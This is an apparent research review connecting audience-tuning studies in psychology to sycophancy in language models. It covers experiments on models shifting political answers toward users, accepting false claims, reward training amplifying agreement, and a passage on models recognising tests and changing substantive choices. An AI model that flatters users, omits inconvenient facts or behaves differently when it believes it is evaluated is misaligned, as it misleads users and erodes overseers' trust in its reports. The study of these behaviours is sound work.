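According to shared reality theory, people take on the audience's view because they are unsure what to think. Kopietz and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by manipulating people's confidence. They asked 74 students to judge ambiguous pictures of social situations, then gave them made-up results. Some read that they were below average at judging other people, and others that they were above average.

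Students who thought they were poor judges tuned their descriptions to the audience, and their recall followed what they had written (correlation 0.75). Students who thought they were good judges didn't tune their descriptions, which fits the theory. But their recall still leaned towards the audience's attitude (p < .01) and had little relation to what they had written (correlation 0.17).

This result seems to conflict with Higgins and Rholes's finding that knowing one person's attitude was not enough to bias memory. Kopietz and colleagues suggest that the confident students may have treated the attitude as extra information about Michael, since Armin knows him and they don't. If so, some of the bias in the standard experiment may also come from this extra information, and comparing recall for the two attitudes would overestimate how much is due to the message.

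There is less evidence on the wish to connect with someone. In *You Are the One I Want to Communicate With!*, participants described an ambiguous target to a desirable or an undesirable partner. Only those with a desirable partner tuned their descriptions, and only they showed the memory bias. People with an undesirable partner may have had no slanted description to remember, so the result is better evidence of why people tune than of why they believe what they said.

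### Which audiences do people believe?

Expertise in the subject is not enough to make an audience convincing. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine describe an experiment in which students wrote about an employee for either a student temp or a member of the company's board, who had more experience of assessing staff. The students tuned to both, but only those writing for the temp showed the memory bias. They also trusted the temp more, on a measure that combined confidence in the person's judgment with a willingness to be close to them.

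An audience's expertise can also help produce the memory bias when the audience belongs to a different group from the speaker. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2017) had Germans describe someone to a Turkish audience. The bias was weaker than with a German audience, but it appeared when the person described was also Turkish, which gave the audience more authority on the subject. It also appeared when the audience was three Turkish people who agreed about the person.

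In some conditions, participants could not record a message because the equipment was unavailable, so the researchers could treat producing a message as one influence alongside the audience's expertise and its agreement. Across their experiments, the bias tended to increase with the number of these influences present. When all of them were present, the bias was as large for a Turkish audience as for a German one, according to the 2021 review by Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff.

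Producing a message therefore looks like one of several ways people become convinced of their audience's view. This would explain why Higgins, Echterhoff and colleagues found in 2007 that a unanimous group could bias people's memory even if they wrote nothing. It also makes the theory harder to refute. An audience might fail to produce the bias because people doubt its knowledge or don't feel close to it, and the theory does not specify how much trust or closeness is enough. To test it convincingly, researchers have to measure trust separately, as in the 2005 experiments, or predict which audience people will believe.

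### Two audiences who disagree

In the studies described so far, each speaker addressed an audience with one attitude. In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) had each participant describe a man called James twice, once for someone who liked him and once for someone who disliked him. Participants worked from a text with favourable, unfavourable and ambiguous passages. They then heard that one audience had recognised James and the other had not.

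The 151 students in the analysis tuned to both audiences. Their first descriptions averaged 1.62 for an audience that liked James and −0.41 for one that disliked him, and their second descriptions averaged 1.74 and −0.97. Everyone had written a more favourable and a less favourable account within a short time. Recall was more favourable if the audience that liked James had recognised him (an average of 0.66) than if the audience that disliked him had (−0.01, p = .007). The order of the descriptions made no significant difference.

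If people simply remembered what they had said, the two descriptions should have roughly cancelled out, or the more recent one should have had more influence. McCann and colleagues (1991) found that the most recent audience had more influence, but they measured attitudes towards the target a week later rather than recall. Mata and Semin (2020) tested memory after each message and found no advantage for either the first or the last audience.

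The study by Pinelli and colleagues also weakens the case for a link between the message and memory, because the slant of the description written for the successful audience did not explain the effect on recall. The researchers suggest that writing two contradictory messages is much like writing none, so people fall back on the attitude of the audience they trust, but they did not measure trust. Participants may also have reasoned that a description which let someone recognise James was probably the more accurate of the two.

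The difference in recall is about 0.43 standard deviations, roughly a third of the difference in the Cologne experiment after successful recognition. The designs differ too much for this to be a straightforward replication, but the result suggests that the effect may be fairly modest in less controlled situations. The bias was also gone a week later among the 109 people who took a second test, whereas Higgins and Rholes had found one after two weeks. Pinelli and colleagues' participants had already tried to recall the text once and had written for both sides, so it is hard to tell why their bias faded.

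### How a biased memory could form

Labels and shared reality can both contribute. Describing Michael as stubborn makes that word easier to retrieve, and the speaker's confidence in the shared view determines whether they use it. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest something similar, citing evidence that people often leave out information that comes readily to mind if they judge it inappropriate to the task.

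Reaction times offer some support. *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory*, a project outline from the German research group FOR 2812, describes experiments in which participants responded faster to traits that matched the audience's attitude than to traits that didn't. The difference was larger among people who reported a stronger sense of shared reality. The researchers think people add general information about a person's traits to their memory of specific events.

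*Modelling the Effect of Audience Tuning on Generative Episodic Memory* (Fayyaz, Altamimi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a computer simulation that uses images of handwritten digits instead of stories about Michael. To imitate the ambiguity of the passages, the researchers generated images halfway between two digits. A program that recognises digits might give one of these images a probability of 0.5 of being a 3 and 0.4 of being an 8. The researchers treated the likelier digit as the positive interpretation and the other as the negative one.

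The simulation first compresses an image into a grid of code numbers, each standing for a visual feature from a learned list. It then deletes a fixed percentage of the numbers at random and keeps the rest as the memory trace, to reflect that people store only part of what they experience.

At recall, a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, fills in the missing numbers. It has learned from many partly hidden digits which features usually occur together, so it can produce a plausible image from an incomplete trace. The researchers also give it the audience's judgment, which biases how it fills the gaps. If the audience sees an 8, the transformer tends to add features of an 8. Another network turns the completed grid back into an image, and the digit recogniser scores whether it looks more like a 3 or an 8. The result can be a clear 8, even though the original looked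 no more like an 8 than a 3.

The simulated messages follow the audience's judgment. Under shared reality, the later memories do too, though less strongly than the messages. Without shared reality, the messages follow the audience's judgment more strongly, but the memories follow it less. Both patterns resemble the human results from 2008.

The simulation reproduces them partly because of what the researchers built into it. When they removed the bias from the transformer, the average leaning stayed near zero. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore showed that biased gap-filling is enough to produce a memory like the ones people report. The simulation does not explain why people believe a fellow student but not a hairdresser, because the researchers decide how the audience's judgment affects recall.

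Kopietz and colleagues found almost no relation between the bias and the number of accurate statements in each participant's recall, with correlations of 0.09 and 0.05 in their two experiments. This is also in some tension with gap-filling, because if the bias enters where the trace is incomplete, we might expect people who have retained less of the original to show more bias. But a count of accurate statements is only a rough guide to what someone has retained, so the result doesn't rule out gap-filling. Fayyaz and colleagues propose asking people for their own judgment before they write, then comparing their later recall with both the original text and their message. That would help distinguish details people have forgotten and filled in from details they still remember but now judge differently.

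## How far do language models move towards a user's stated view?

Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models tended to give the answer a user seemed to prefer. Experiments from 2026 measure how far the answers move and which signals from the user move them.

### Stating an opinion and stating an identity

The news item about air quality standards comes from a set that Fu and colleagues built to separate the effect of a user's opinion from that of the user's political group. They started with 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote each dilemma with a left-leaning and a right-leaning response, and American annotators agreed with its labels for 93.5% of them. GPT-4.1 then wrote a news item for each dilemma.

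The researchers gave the items to 13 models under four conditions. In the baseline condition, a model received only the item and an instruction to give an opinion in at most 200 words. In the opinion condition, the user also argued passionately for one side but gave no hint of who they were. In the identity condition, the user said nothing about the item, but the developer's instructions described the user's political group. The last condition combined an opinion with an identity. The descriptions covered nine groups from a 2021 Pew Research Center classification of the American public, ranging from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives.

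Three language models scored each answer from −10 (extremely left-leaning) to +10 (extremely right-leaning), and the researchers averaged their scores. The shift is the difference between this average and the average for the baseline answer.

All 13 models moved towards the presumed politics of the user's group, even though the user had expressed no opinion. Most also moved towards a stated opinion when given no other information about the user. But the models that reacted strongly to one signal tended to react weakly to the other. For three of the models, the table gives the gap between answers to right-leaning and left-leaning users.

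| Model | Gap from identity alone | Gap from opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral AI) | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two gaps was −0.76. Thirteen models are too few to establish an exact ranking, but a test that used only stated opinions would make Kimi-K2.5 look resistant to users' politics, although it was among the models that reacted most to users' identity.

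Kimi-K2.5 moved against the stated opinion, leaning left when the user argued for the right and vice versa. It may have been adding what the user left out rather than disagreeing. The judges saw the news item and the model's answer, but not the user's argument. If a user has already complained at length about compliance costs, a model might write its 200 words about the growth in renewable energy. The judges would score that answer as left-leaning, although the conversation covered both sides. Judges who read the whole exchange could check whether this happened.

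The identity cue also described the group's politics. Besides being mostly White, older and highly religious, 97% of Faith and Flag Conservatives are Republicans or lean that way, and 75% favour military strength over diplomacy. A model given this description can easily infer such a user's likely view on military spending. The instructions also told the model that its analysis was for a user with this background, and a developer who wrote that might well want a tailored answer.

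These results therefore apply most directly to products that give a model a political profile of the user. They may not hold for a passing remark such as "I'm a conservative". When the researchers moved the description from the developer's instructions into the user's message, Qwen3-32B still reacted to it, but they tested this on only 30 items.

### When the user gives both

When models received both an identity and an opinion, they shifted by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points in either direction, depending on the model. The shifts from each signal alone add up to between 6.6 and 10.5 points.

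Part of this shortfall is unsurprising, because many of the users argued against their own group's usual position and opposing effects should partly cancel out. But the shifts also fell short of the sum when the opinion matched the group, averaging 5.4 to 6.4 points, compared with 3.9 to 5.0 when the two conflicted. The scale may explain some of this, since an answer that already scores 9 can move only one more point. A group description and an opinion from the same side also carry much of the same information, so the second adds little to the first.

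When a user's identity and stated opinion conflicted, the identity sometimes had more influence. For example, when a user from the Committed Conservatives group argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi-K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost seven points to the right.

However, some of these opinions may not have conflicted with the usual views of the user's group. GPT-4.1 had to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument in the voice of each group. In one published example, a member of the Outsider Left is supposed to argue against a legal right to parental leave. The text begins with a cousin who arranged some time off with her boss, but it ends by asking whether it's time to make paid leave "a right, not a favor". If GPT-4.1 often had this much trouble arguing against a group's usual views, then in some cases where the user's identity seemed to have more influence than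 their argument, the argument also supported the group's view.

More extreme users did not always produce larger shifts. Six of the 13 models moved less far to the right for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for Committed Conservatives, who are less extreme. Fu and colleagues read the answers and found that these models tended to switch to detached analysis for the more extreme group, noting that the text was aimed at its members but not adopting their viewpoint.

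### What the models leave out

The judges also checked each answer for specific kinds of bias. They found that 9% of baseline answers omitted one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. This rose to 20% when the model was given only the user's identity, 28% when it was given only their opinion and 39% when it was given both. The share of answers that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% at baseline to 30%, 38% and 49% in the same three conditions.

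For the item about air quality, an omission could mean discussing the compliance spending without mentioning the investment in renewable energy. The students whom Manis and colleagues studied apparently slanted their summaries through emphasis or wording instead. An omission is harder for the audience to notice, because a user who reads only the answer can't see what is missing. (In this experiment the user had the news item to compare it with, but people often ask a model about something they haven't read.)

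Fu and colleagues also tested whether giving the model a political identity would protect it from the user's influence. They told five of the models to play a member of the Outsider Left, a centrist group or the Faith and Flag Conservatives. The assigned identity accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in the answers' political scores, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the answers shifted with the user. A model that plays a conservative starts further to the right, but a left-leaning user still shifts its answers about as far as before.

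### How reliable are the judges?

The three judges agreed closely about the baseline answers, with rank correlations of at least 0.91 between each pair. They agreed less about the shifts, particularly when the user had given both an identity and an opinion. In that condition, the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.76. Three people then rated 100 answers from the same condition. Their average ratings correlated with the judges' scores at 0.63, so the judges' scores account for about 40% of the variation in the human ratings.

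The judges' scores may also overstate how far answers move towards the user. Fu and colleagues reproduce an answer that Llama 3.3 70B gave to the user who had seen what regulations did to local businesses. It dwells on the burden for small businesses and families, calls the regulations well-intentioned and suggests looking for an approach that considers both the environment and the local economy. It leans towards the user in that it doesn't mention the investment in renewable energy. The judges gave it an average of +8.5, in the range for answers that explicitly prioritise right-leaning values, but many readers would probably put it closer to the middle.

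Two of the three judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B, were also among the 13 models tested. The direction of the shifts is therefore more trustworthy than their size, and the results for users who gave both signals are the least certain. The researchers also used only one message per conversation and set the models to reason as little as possible, so the figures don't cover users who keep pressing or models that think for longer.

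### Multiple-choice answers and loaded words

For part of *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) had models answer on a five-point scale, which avoided the problem of judging the answers. They tested ten models on ten contentious topics, including abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza, with questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They registered their predictions in advance.

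In one part of the study, the researchers added a short biography of the user to each survey question. They varied the user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education to create 2,700 profiles. Only ideology changed the answers much. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.83 points for Cohere's Command A to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The gap was smaller for two newer closed models, at 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna.

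Ideology accounted for between 10% and 37% of the variation that remained after allowing for the other factors, depending on the model. No other attribute accounted for more than 2%. Fu and colleagues used descriptions that mixed demographic facts with political ones, so the models they tested probably reacted mainly to the politics. We shouldn't conclude that a user's age or race alone would have moved those models nearly as much.

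The two studies use different scales, but we can express each gap as a share of its scale's full range.

| Study | What the model knew about the user | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Description of a political group | 20% (Mistral Small 3.2) | 79% (Kimi-K2.5) |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | Biography with a stated ideology | 15% (Claude Haiku 5.5) | 37% (Qwen 3.6 27B) |

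The larger gaps in the study by Fu and colleagues aren't surprising, because their models received a detailed political profile and wrote a short commentary, which leaves more room for a slant than choosing one of five answers. In the first Cologne experiment, people's descriptions of Michael differed by 19% of the coders' scale, depending on whether Armin liked him. In the second, descriptions for a fellow student differed by 32%. The smaller shifts in language models are about as large as people's, though this is only a rough comparison because a description of a person is not a political opinion.

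The closed models also declined to answer more often. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of the questions that included a biography. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable answer to only 59% of them even after several attempts, so Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left it out of this comparison. Gemini failed to answer more often for conservative users than for liberal ones, which is another user-dependent difference, but one that an average of its usable answers would not show.

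A user's choice of words can also signal a view. The researchers asked the same question in two versions, for example one with "undocumented migrants" and the other with "illegal immigrants". Every model leaned towards the side associated with the wording. Changing the wording reversed which side the open-weight models supported in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the closed models. The closed models varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

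The two questions in each of these pairs are not strictly the same. "Illegal" draws attention to the law, which a model could reasonably take into account. This problem is greater in another part of the study, where the questions contained a political assumption. One version might stress the pressure immigration puts on public services, and the other its contribution to economic growth. These assumptions moved free-text answers by 0.70 to 2.21 points, more than word choice did for most models. But someone who accepts both claims could answer the two questions differently without contradicting themselves.

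Wording that favoured the side liberal users tend to take moved answers by an average of 0.74 points from the baseline, while wording that favoured the other side moved them by 0.23. Studies often find that language models lean left to begin with. If these models did too, the liberal wording favoured views closer to their own, which might explain the difference.

### Does it matter how far away the user's view is?

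Social psychologists have long suggested that people accept views close to their own but reject those too far away. Sherif and Hovland (1961) called the range of views a person accepts the "latitude of acceptance". *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested whether language models have a similar range.

In the first of three studies, the researchers gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7. For seven of the models, the researchers could read the probability the model gave to each number, so they could detect a change even if the most likely answer stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't provide these probabilities, so they collected 20 answers to each question from it.

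They then presented the dilemma again, along with the model's earlier answer and a persuasive argument for another position. If the model had answered 5, an argument for 3 was two steps away and an argument for 1 was four.

The models' average answers closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the argument was one or two steps away, but only 7% to 24% when it was four or more steps away. The drop was statistically significant in five of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the opposite pattern, accommodating distant views more.

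A model that closes 40% of a two-step gap and one that closes 16% of a five-step gap both move by 0.8 points. The drop in these percentages could therefore occur in a model that moves by the same small amount in response to any argument, however far the user's view is from its own. The drop is still evidence against the idea that models simply adopt the user's view, since a model that did so would close most of the gap at any distance.

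Wang and Koch found some better evidence of a limit when they also measured how much probability moved to the exact answer that the argument recommended. When that answer was close to the model's earlier one, it often gained a large share of the probability that the earlier answer lost. At a distance of two steps, for example, the share was 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 80% in Qwen-3.7-Max. At four steps or more, the models still lost confidence in their earlier answer, but almost none of that probability went to the recommended one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never shifted to the recommended answer in 157 such trials.

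But this measure can understate the effect of distant arguments. If an argument moves a model halfway from 7 to 1, the model ends up at 4, and the measure counts the argument as a failure. Together, the two measures suggest that models partly concede to a distant view, but don't establish that models reject it.

Wang and Koch estimated that acceptance of the exact position levels off at a distance of about 2.3 to 3.6 steps in the older models and 4.0 to 4.6 steps in the newer ones, so the newer models accepted a wider range of views. To check whether the distant arguments were just worse, the researchers had another model rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and how well they fitted the position they defended. Adjusting for these ratings and for the arguments' length and tone changed the estimated effect of distance by no more than 19%.

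Since the model always received an argument, some of the movement may have been justified. To measure sycophancy, the researchers would also need to state the user's position without a reason and see how much of the shift remained. (A separate study varied who supposedly held the view.)

### Are answers about facts more stable?

Wang and Koch repeated the procedure with 17 factual questions, each with only two possible answers. They used four models and kept only questions that a model usually got right. Distance had no significant effect in three of the models, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move towards the wrong answer at all. Wang and Koch concluded that the effect of distance is specific to moral judgements.

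That conclusion goes further than the data support. With 17 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The scale also means something different for factual questions, where the positions between "true" and "false" are only degrees of confidence. On a moral question, such as whether it's wrong to break a promise, the intermediate positions include views that a sensible person might hold. Qwen-3.7-Max's result is evidence that facts can be more stable than moral views, but it can't show whether distance matters, because the model didn't move.

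Smaller models can be far less stable on facts. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights on 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, each worded in 19 ways. After showing a model each claim, they asked it whether the true answer was correct and whether the false one was. They counted the model as following the claim only if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one. They left out facts that the model didn't know without the claim, so a wrong answer could not simply reflect ignorance.

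On average across the models, the most persuasive wordings included formal language, appeals to an authority such as the World Factbook, and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France." Addressing the model like a small child was also persuasive ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"). The least persuasive wordings included tentative statements, questions and reports of other people's beliefs.

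Much of this is reasonable. Someone who says that London "might be" the capital is less committed to the claim than someone who cites a reference work, and a brother's belief is not necessarily the user's. It is even less worrying that "Suppose London is the capital of France" works, since the user has asked the model to accept the claim for the sake of argument. The effect of the child-directed wording is harder to defend, because that wording adds no evidence and doesn't ask the model to imagine anything.

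Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones. Du and colleagues speculate that larger models may store facts more firmly. The Qwen models that were further trained to follow instructions showed no such trend. This training generally made models less likely to follow false claims, but Qwen3-8B followed them 18.1 percentage points more often after the training than before.

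### Stating a belief and asking for support

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared stating a belief, such as "I believe abortion is totally justified", with openly asking the model to support it. Each prompt stated a belief on one of ten topics and ended with a yes-or-no question. Some prompts also told the model to focus on reasons and evidence that supported the user's view, or on those that challenged it. The researchers tested six models and sent each prompt ten times.

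The prompts were balanced so that a model with a fixed opinion would match the user's belief half the time. For example, a model that always says abortion is justified agrees with the users who believe this and disagrees with those who believe the opposite. If the model always answers yes or no, a score of 0.5 therefore means that the user's belief made no difference.

| Model | Follows a request to support or challenge | Agrees with a belief the user only states |
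|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Apertus 70B | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The explicit request had a much larger effect in every model. When the user only stated a belief, the highest score was 0.57, which is what we'd expect from a model that follows the user in about one case in seven and ignores them in the rest. Gemini 3 Pro's score slightly understates its agreement, because it avoided answering yes or no in 7.6% of these cases. When it did answer yes or no, it agreed with the user 54% of the time.

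Llama 3.3 70B moved further towards a stated opinion than any other model in Fu and colleagues' experiment, but in Adas and colleagues' experiment it agreed with users slightly less than half the time. The methods probably account for much of the difference. Fu and colleagues gave the model a whole argument and measured the slant of a 200-word commentary. Adas and colleagues gave it one sentence and asked yes-or-no questions about extreme claims, such as whether abortion is "totally" justified. A yes-or-no answer changes only when the user's belief is enough to reverse the verdict, so a model can stress the facts each user would like and still give users with opposing views the same answer.

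The belief had no detectable effect on answers about DNA, gravity or the angles of a triangle. It had a small effect for climate change, free speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War, with scores between 0.54 and 0.57, but not for abortion. This only partly supports a division between facts and opinions, because the researchers classed climate change as an opinion topic even though their question, whether human activity is its main cause, has a factual answer. They also treated the ten repetitions of each prompt as independent, which makes these small effects look more certain than they are.

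Explicit requests affected even the answers to factual questions, with scores of 0.75 for the question about triangles, 0.68 for gravity and 0.63 for DNA. Some models justified the switch by reinterpreting the question. When asked to challenge the belief that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, they could answer no and point out that this isn't true on a sphere. The point about spheres is correct, but the answer would mislead a student checking their homework.

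Some of this is instruction-following rather than sycophancy, since a user who asks for the case against their own view has asked for a one-sided answer. The final yes or no is a problem because a reader may take it as the model's own verdict. Three of the models had adjustable reasoning levels, and a high setting gave nearly the same results as a medium one.

### The newest models

None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The newest models tested were Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which reacted less to a user's ideology than the open-weight models did. These two closed models differ from the open ones in developer and training as well as age, so the results don't show whether newer models will react even less. The other results show no consistent trend either. The newer models in Wang and Koch's study accepted a wider range of moral views than the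 older ones, and GPT-6 Luna often changed sides when a question was reworded.

Developers publish some tests of their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "slightly more even-handed on political prompts" than Claude Opus 5. A model can be even-handed and still change its answers to suit the user, since a sycophantic model that agreed with every liberal and every conservative would treat the two sides equally.

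Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures on this. Anthropic examined its models' internal states during automated behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5, it found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The problem probably affects Claude Fable 5.2 as well, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

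The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This matters for repeating these experiments on the newest models, because a survey question below a paragraph about the user's age, race and ideology looks much more like a test than a political remark halfway through an ordinary chat does. A model that ignores the paragraph might still go along with the remark.

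## Why do language models move towards the user?

People adapt a description to a listener partly so that the listener will understand it. They also have the two motives described by shared reality theory, a relational motive to get along with the listener and an epistemic motive to settle on a view when they are unsure what to think.

We can't check a language model for motives, but we can look for causes that have similar effects. Training on human ratings rewards answers that please people, so it is the obvious counterpart of wanting to get along. A model might also treat the user's opinion as evidence, much as an unsure student relies on Armin. A counterpart of the wish to be understood could explain why a model simplifies its wording for a beginner, but not why its opinion of the air quality rules changes with the user. A model trained to predict text may also continue a conversation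 the way like-minded people usually would, a possible cause that has no clear counterpart among the human motives.

### A speaker who weighs accuracy against approval

Linguists and psychologists have modeled the conflict between accuracy and approval mathematically. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a speaker chooses words according to how useful they are. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes a version in which usefulness combines how informative the words are with how much the listener will like what the words lead them to believe. A speaker who gives the listener's feelings enough weight will tell white lies such as "your talk was amazing". According to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), later models by Yoon and others also include speakers' desire to appear both kind and honest.

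A simpler version scores an answer as (1 − w) × accuracy + w × approval, where w is the weight of approval, from 0 to 1. Suppose a user who dislikes the air quality rules asks a model about them, and a balanced answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while an answer that agrees with the user scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total is 0.9 − 0.5w for the balanced answer and 0.6 + 0.3w for the agreeing one, so the balanced answer scores higher when w is below 0.375 and the agreeing answer scores higher when w is above it. If w is 0.5, for example, the agreeing answer scores 0.75 and the balanced one 0.65.

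*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) applied the fuller model to language models. The researchers collected answers to a polite speech task and estimated the weights for informing, pleasing and self-presentation that best fit them. Such weights summarise a pattern of choices but don't establish that the network itself weighs one goal against another.

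The model could also make the same choice because it takes the user's opinion as evidence. It might raise its estimate of the agreeing answer's accuracy to 0.85 and lower its estimate for the balanced one to 0.8. It would then choose the agreeing answer even if approval had no weight. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to vary the approval at stake and the quality of the evidence separately.

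### How training can strengthen agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model more likely to give answers that score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts people's ratings. It usually also penalises the language model for differing too much from its original version. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how this affects agreement with false claims. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers.

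Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, and the model then agrees 40% of the time. If corrections scored one point higher instead, agreement would fall to 8%. Training that favours agreement has little effect on a claim that the original model almost always corrects. If the model originally agreed only 1% of the time, it would still agree less than 3% of the time after training.

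Training can increase agreement even when corrections earn more reward on average. For example, every correction might earn 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn nothing and the tenth, which is unusually charming, earns 5. Agreeing answers then earn 0.5 points on average. If 20% of answers agree before training, gentle training (β = 0.1) lowers that share slightly, to 19%, but strong training (β = 1) raises it to 59% because it favours the few answers with the highest rewards.

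The researchers found that the reward favoured agreement on a substantial share of the prompts they tested. They propose adding a penalty for agreement to the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. This would not remove any sycophancy the model had before that training.

### Do people prefer agreeing answers?

The calculation matters only if raters favour agreement, and evidence suggests they do so weakly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed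 an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

The same researchers tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored answers that endorsed a misconception above bare corrections 95% of the time. This comparison favored the endorsing answers, because the researchers had selected each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no explanation. When the corrections explained the mistake, the endorsing answers usually scored lower, but they still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

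Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions, so a wish to have their own opinions confirmed doesn't explain their choices. They probably found some of the false answers convincing, which means raters can reward agreement with a mistaken user without enjoying flattery.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* revises this account by distinguishing agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which uses raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

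When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. So it matters who does the rating and what the developer asks them to judge. Even if the ratings are sound, a model may learn to agree with users who are wrong, because agreement and reward will tend to go together if most users in the data are right.

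The rater can also be another language model. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with automated judges whose scoring instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The researchers had looked for values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that well-meant scoring instructions can cause the problem, but not that they usually do. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it.

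### Agreement before preference training

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and that this training increased some forms of sycophancy but not all. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed the whole training process in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The models' developers first trained them to predict text, then fine-tuned them on example questions and answers, and then trained them on preferences. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

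The table averages the published scores for the three models. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Text prediction | Example answers | Preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Takes the user's side on a matter of opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user or avoids challenging them in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

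Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers had a much larger effect on sycophancy about opinions and personal matters. Most of the final rise on matters of opinion comes from OLMo 3, which went from 82% to 94% in the stage meant to reward verifiable answers.

These results don't rule out human preferences as a cause. If some of the example answers came from existing chatbots, training on them could pass on habits that those chatbots had learned from human ratings. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and a commercial developer may train more heavily for human approval. OpenAI blamed the behavior of its GPT-4o update on a reward based partly on users' clicks.

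Researchers also disagree about whether untuned models, which are trained only to predict text, are sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in untuned models, but that the blogger nostalgebraist did not find it in a later test of OpenAI's models. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), untuned models often kept their positions under pressure for longer than their chat versions did. When a user pressed an unethical view, Qwen-2.5-72B kept its position for an average of 1.77 turns out of five before further training and 1.32 after it. But in the first row of the table, the untuned models changed their answers most often. An untuned model's answers may be unstable, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a concession to the user.

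### Continuing a conversation between like-minded people

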